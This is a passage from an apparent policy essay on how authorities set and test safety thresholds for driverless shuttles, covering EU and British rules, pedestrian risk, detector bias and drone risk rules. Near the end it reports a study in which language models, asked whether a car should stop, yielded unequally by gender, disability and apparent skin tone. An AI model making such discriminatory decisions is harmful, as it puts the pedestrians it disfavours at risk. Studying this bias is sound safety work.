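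Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues for fleets that start small and grow, in which each period of safe driving is used to justify a limited amount of further driving. After an update that changes how the vehicle drives, the maker could install the new version in a few vehicles first and compare them with the rest of the fleet on the same streets during the same weeks. Changes in weather and traffic would affect this comparison much less.

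### Forecasts checked against what happened

Makers could best test these methods by publishing forecasts and comparing them with what followed. Before each release, a maker would state how many minor collisions, injury crashes and emergency stops it expects per million kilometres, with a range for each, and which method produced the forecast. Afterwards it would publish the counts and the distance driven. ISO 21448 already calls for makers to monitor the accuracy of the risk estimate they made at release, according to Betschinske and colleagues. EU rules require an annual comparison with the performance the authority assessed. Publishing the forecasts and results would let outsiders compare the methods across companies.

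If a method's 90 percent ranges are accurate, about 18 of 20 independent outcomes should fall inside them, and five or more would fall outside by chance only about 4 percent of the time. Researchers would need to analyse forecasts for new cities and major updates separately, because a method could do well on familiar streets and fail in a new city. If simulation predicted injury crashes accurately in new cities, authorities could reasonably require less test driving there.

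Predicting minor collisions accurately would not prove that a method can also predict deaths. Testing this would require pooled data from many fleets. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 500 million hours of driving would produce about 50 deaths, enough to tell clearly whether the true rate was twice the forecast rate.

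## How much risk is acceptable, and for whom?

An authority that could predict exactly how many people a shuttle will kill would still have to decide whether that number is low enough. Governments mostly choose between four thresholds. A vehicle may have to be no worse than the average human driver, or as good as a competent and careful one. It may have to stay below an absolute number, such as δ, the failure limit that Levy and Perl want the public to debate. Or its maker may have to reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, an idea from British workplace safety law. Since a 1949 court case about the death of a miner, employers there have had to take every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

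### Three shuttles and four thresholds

Suppose minibuses with drivers cause 12 deaths per 100 million hours, and drunk, tired and distracted drivers account for 5 percent of the hours and half the deaths. The other drivers cause 6 deaths in 95 million hours, or 6.3 per 100 million, which could serve as the rate for competent and careful driving. The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 10 per 100 million. Three shuttles, A, B and C, apply for approval with rates of 11, 8 and 5 deaths per 100 million hours. The makers of A and B have no affordable improvements left, but the maker of C could prevent more deaths at little expense by making the shuttle slow down beside parked vans.

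| Threshold | Shuttle A (11) | Shuttle B (8) | Shuttle C (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver (12) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Absolute number (10) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Competent and careful driver (6.3) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The safest shuttle fails the test of reasonable practicability and the most dangerous one passes, because the result depends on whether further safety measures are worth their cost, not on how much risk remains. British regulators therefore usually combine this test with a maximum level of risk that applies regardless of cost.

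Slowing down beside parked vans, the precaution that C's maker neglected, would cost very little. In the earlier injury estimate for one shuttle, children stepping out from behind vans accounted for 0.2 serious injuries a year. Passing 100 metres of parked vans at 20 km/h instead of 30 adds 6 seconds to a trip, or 67 hours a year over 40,000 passenger trips. At €20 an hour, that time is worth about €1,300, or €6,700 for each serious injury prevented if slowing down prevents them all.

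Comparing a vehicle with the average driver makes sense if people would otherwise drive, because rejecting shuttle A would leave minibuses on the road that kill slightly more people. But the result depends on how well people drive locally. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had 2.7 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, so the same vehicle could pass in one city and fail in the other. An absolute limit on risk avoids this inconsistency, but it can keep out a vehicle that would save lives where people drive badly.

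### The EU and British tests

The EU compares a driverless vehicle with a manually driven one in a comparable service. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with them than without them.

The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport opened a consultation on it in June with *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

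The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The Department for Transport argues that a higher standard would have no agreed definition, would go beyond the UN rules and would delay vehicles that could save lives. The law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland had also suggested the option of a standard based on a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Under that option, a shuttle could hit a child who runs out from behind a van and still meet the standard, if a court would not have blamed a human driver.

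The draft contains no numerical target. Small fleets cannot supply enough data to test one, police crash records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures arrive only after approval. The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The Department for Transport reasons that a vehicle which behaves like a careful and competent driver will be as safe as one. That inference is weak for a trained network. A human who passes a driving test can almost certainly recognise someone pushing a bicycle, but a shuttle could drive smoothly, obey every sign and still fail to recognise that person.

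Even "careful and competent" needs a definition. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, takes it to mean a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Participants in British public workshops suggested the advanced driving test. An authority could measure a vehicle's driving against either standard, but neither gives a rate of deaths or injuries.

The Act's aim of safer roads can be a stricter standard than the comparison with careful drivers, because whether it is met depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. If a fleet drives as well as careful drivers and causes six deaths, but its passengers would otherwise have taken buses that would have caused two, the fleet has made the roads more dangerous.

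| | EU regulation | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Manually driven vehicle in a comparable service | Careful and competent human driver |
| Overall effect | Risk must not rise | Roads must be safer than without automated vehicles |
| Protection of particular groups | No increase in any safety-relevant scenario | No "disproportionate" increase for any group of road users |
| Figure for deaths | 10⁻⁷ per hour, indicative | None |
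| Status | In force | Draft |

Britain's Department for Transport explains its draft principle by saying that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but the principle itself rules out only a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. A maker could argue that a small increase in risk for pedestrians is proportionate to a large benefit for passengers.

The draft also requires comparisons with human drivers to use data from similar places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The Department for Transport nevertheless cites Waymo's American record as evidence that current vehicles outperform average drivers. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that results from American cities will carry over to London's complex streets. The national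 government needs the consent of London's transport authority to issue permits for driverless passenger services there, and the committee wants the city to issue the permits instead.

### A lower total with more pedestrian deaths

Suppose automated vehicles replace human drivers across a region, and people travel and walk as much as before:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants killed | 100 | 60 | −40 |
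| Pedestrians killed | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Total | 150 | 120 | −30 |

Self-driving vehicles could reduce total road deaths by 20 percent while raising a pedestrian's risk of death by 20 percent, if they were excellent at avoiding other cars but often detected pedestrians late. A single limit on total deaths would let the makers keep this design, and they might have little commercial reason to change it because pedestrians are not their customers.

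The number of pedestrian deaths can also be misleading. If people walked 20 percent farther because the streets felt safer, a rise from 50 deaths to 60 would mean the same risk per kilometre walked. An authority therefore needs to know how much people walk as well as how many die.

Under the European Commission's regulation on driverless vehicles, the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside. When every option puts someone's life at risk, the vehicle must not weigh people by personal characteristics. It may not, for example, steer towards an old man to spare a young one.

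Both rules concern how the vehicle makes decisions, so they might not prevent the ten extra deaths. A maker could give every life the same weight in its software and still sell a vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians. The requirement that risk not rise in any safety-relevant scenario is more useful here, because a pedestrian crossing the road is such a scenario.

The Commission's own cut-in rule does not fully fit the principle of protecting people outside the vehicle, because it favours a shuttle's standing passengers over the people in the other vehicle.

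The ban on weighing personal characteristics still allows a shuttle to slow down near a school. Under the same regulation, the vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions should take people's vulnerability into account. Slowing down for children makes a collision less likely without sacrificing anyone else.

### Who is harder to detect

A network can also shift risk onto some pedestrians by detecting them less reliably. The most detailed comparison by age and skin tone, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. The researchers labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured. Only one dataset had skin-tone labels, which covered 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people.

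The first version reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often. The revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, no longer supports the original title:

| Average share missed by eight detectors | All images | Night only |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | 44.0% |

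The average differences by skin tone were not statistically significant, and three of the detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. The gap between children and adults was significant for every detector, and in relative terms it was largest for the detectors that were best at finding adults. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1 percent of adults and 26.6 percent of children, about five times the rate, while the weakest detector missed 45 percent of adults and 61 percent of children. Choosing a detector by its average recall would therefore have helped both groups but made the relative gap between them much larger.

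Children's size is a likely cause. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to take up less of the image. A child 1.1 metres tall standing 15 metres away looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 24 metres. A network that detected all figures of the same apparent size equally well would still tend to detect a child later than an adult, and the shuttle needs the same distance to stop for both.

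*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of the newer general-purpose detector YOLOv12 on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, but did not compare age groups or skin tones. The detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually appears. Hiding a person's legs also reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body, and parked cars usually hide the legs.

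*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports no significant skin-tone bias in the detector YOLO11, but it used general photographs instead of street scenes. Few tests compare age groups because the usual datasets do not record pedestrians' ages, as *LTV-YOLO* (2026) explains. The old results therefore do not show how often a current shuttle misses children, particularly if it also has lidar, but they are a good reason to require the manufacturer to measure that rate.

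Even a vehicle that detects everyone equally well can treat them differently. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models whether a car should stop. They wrote 3,157 descriptions of someone about to cross, changing only the person's traits. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92 percent of people whose gender was described as unclear or not given, 61 percent of women and 10 percent of people described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95 percent of people described as paralysed and at least 99.6 percent of people in every other disability category.

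In tests of image-processing models on real photographs, Qwen-2.5-VL decided to stop for 7 percent of pedestrians it judged to be fair-skinned and none it judged to have dark skin. This result is weaker evidence, because the photographs also differed in other ways and the model itself guessed the skin tone. A model that stops for so few pedestrians is unfit to drive in any case. None of these models was controlling a car, but developers are experimenting with similar ones for driving decisions.

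Human drivers discriminate too. Yoldas and colleagues cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32 percent longer for drivers to let them cross. A vehicle that copied this behaviour could match the average human driver and still discriminate.

### How drone rules count people on the ground

European drone rules take into account how many bystanders an aircraft could hit. Under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS, an operator looks up a ground-risk class in a table. The class depends on the aircraft's size and top speed and on the highest population density beneath the flight. Part of the table in version 2.5 looks like this:

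| People per km² | Up to 1 m wide, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m wide, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m wide, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area without bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose a crashing drone sweeps 60 square metres of ground and kills everyone there. Over a district with 2,500 people per square kilometre, about the average density of Hamburg, a crash would kill an average of 0.15 people. SORA's target is at most one death on the ground per million flight hours, so the drone may crash only about once in 150,000 hours. Over countryside with 25 people per square kilometre, it could crash about once in 1,500 hours and still meet the target.

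Operators can lower the class by, for example, flying when fewer people are outside or fitting a parachute, if they can show that the measure works. The final class and the risk of a mid-air collision determine how strict the remaining safety requirements are. An operation above class 7 is too risky for this procedure.

A street version could likewise require stronger evidence where a shuttle meets more people. ISO 26262's exposure rating cannot do this well, because any street where people cross all day already gets the highest class. Residents per square kilometre would also be a poor measure, because a school entrance is crowded at eight in the morning and empty at ten. The authority would need counts of people crossing in front of vehicles, by hour and place, along with the sightlines and the vehicle's speed and mass. If 60 people an hour cross in front of the shuttle on one street and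 6 on another, the first street might belong one class higher.

The comparison with drones has limits because a drone normally endangers people on the ground only when something goes wrong, while a shuttle can hit someone even when it works as designed. SORA also counts everyone on the ground alike, so a version for street vehicles would need separate counts of children and other groups that the network may fail to detect more often.

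### One overall limit or separate limits

The best argument for a single overall limit is that it saves the most lives. In the example with 30 fewer deaths, an authority that rejected the vehicles because of the ten additional pedestrian deaths would allow 30 more deaths each year. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so many of those who bear the extra risk also benefit.

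Separate limits are also harder to test. If a network misses 1 percent of adults and 2 percent of children, a tester needs about 2,300 people from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Children made up 3 percent of the people Li and colleagues labelled by age, so a random sample would need almost 80,000 pedestrians to include that many children. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level have a 40 percent chance of showing at least one difference that does not exist.

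The case for separate risk limits for passengers and pedestrians starts with consent. Passengers choose to board the shuttle and benefit from the trip, while a pedestrian has no say in whether it drives past. Children often cannot avoid the street and are less able to get out of the way. The safety charity RoSPA also warns that comparisons with human drivers as a group can hide important differences, such as those between experienced and impaired drivers.

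A separate limit need not mean losing the 30 lives. The authority could tell the makers to have the vehicles slow down where people cross, which might prevent the ten additional deaths while keeping most of the benefit to occupants. The authority rarely has to choose between approving the vehicles unchanged and rejecting them. The argument for a single limit is strongest when no such improvement is available, and the makers should have to show that none is.

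Data can show whether pedestrian deaths have risen, whether children are harder to detect at the same distance, and how many deaths a lower speed would prevent. Deciding how many occupants' lives justify one additional pedestrian death also requires a value judgment. In the example, the vehicles save four occupants for every additional pedestrian who dies. Two authorities that agreed on every number could still reach different decisions. One that gave a pedestrian's death more than four times the weight of an occupant's would reject the vehicles, while one that gave both the same weight would accept them.
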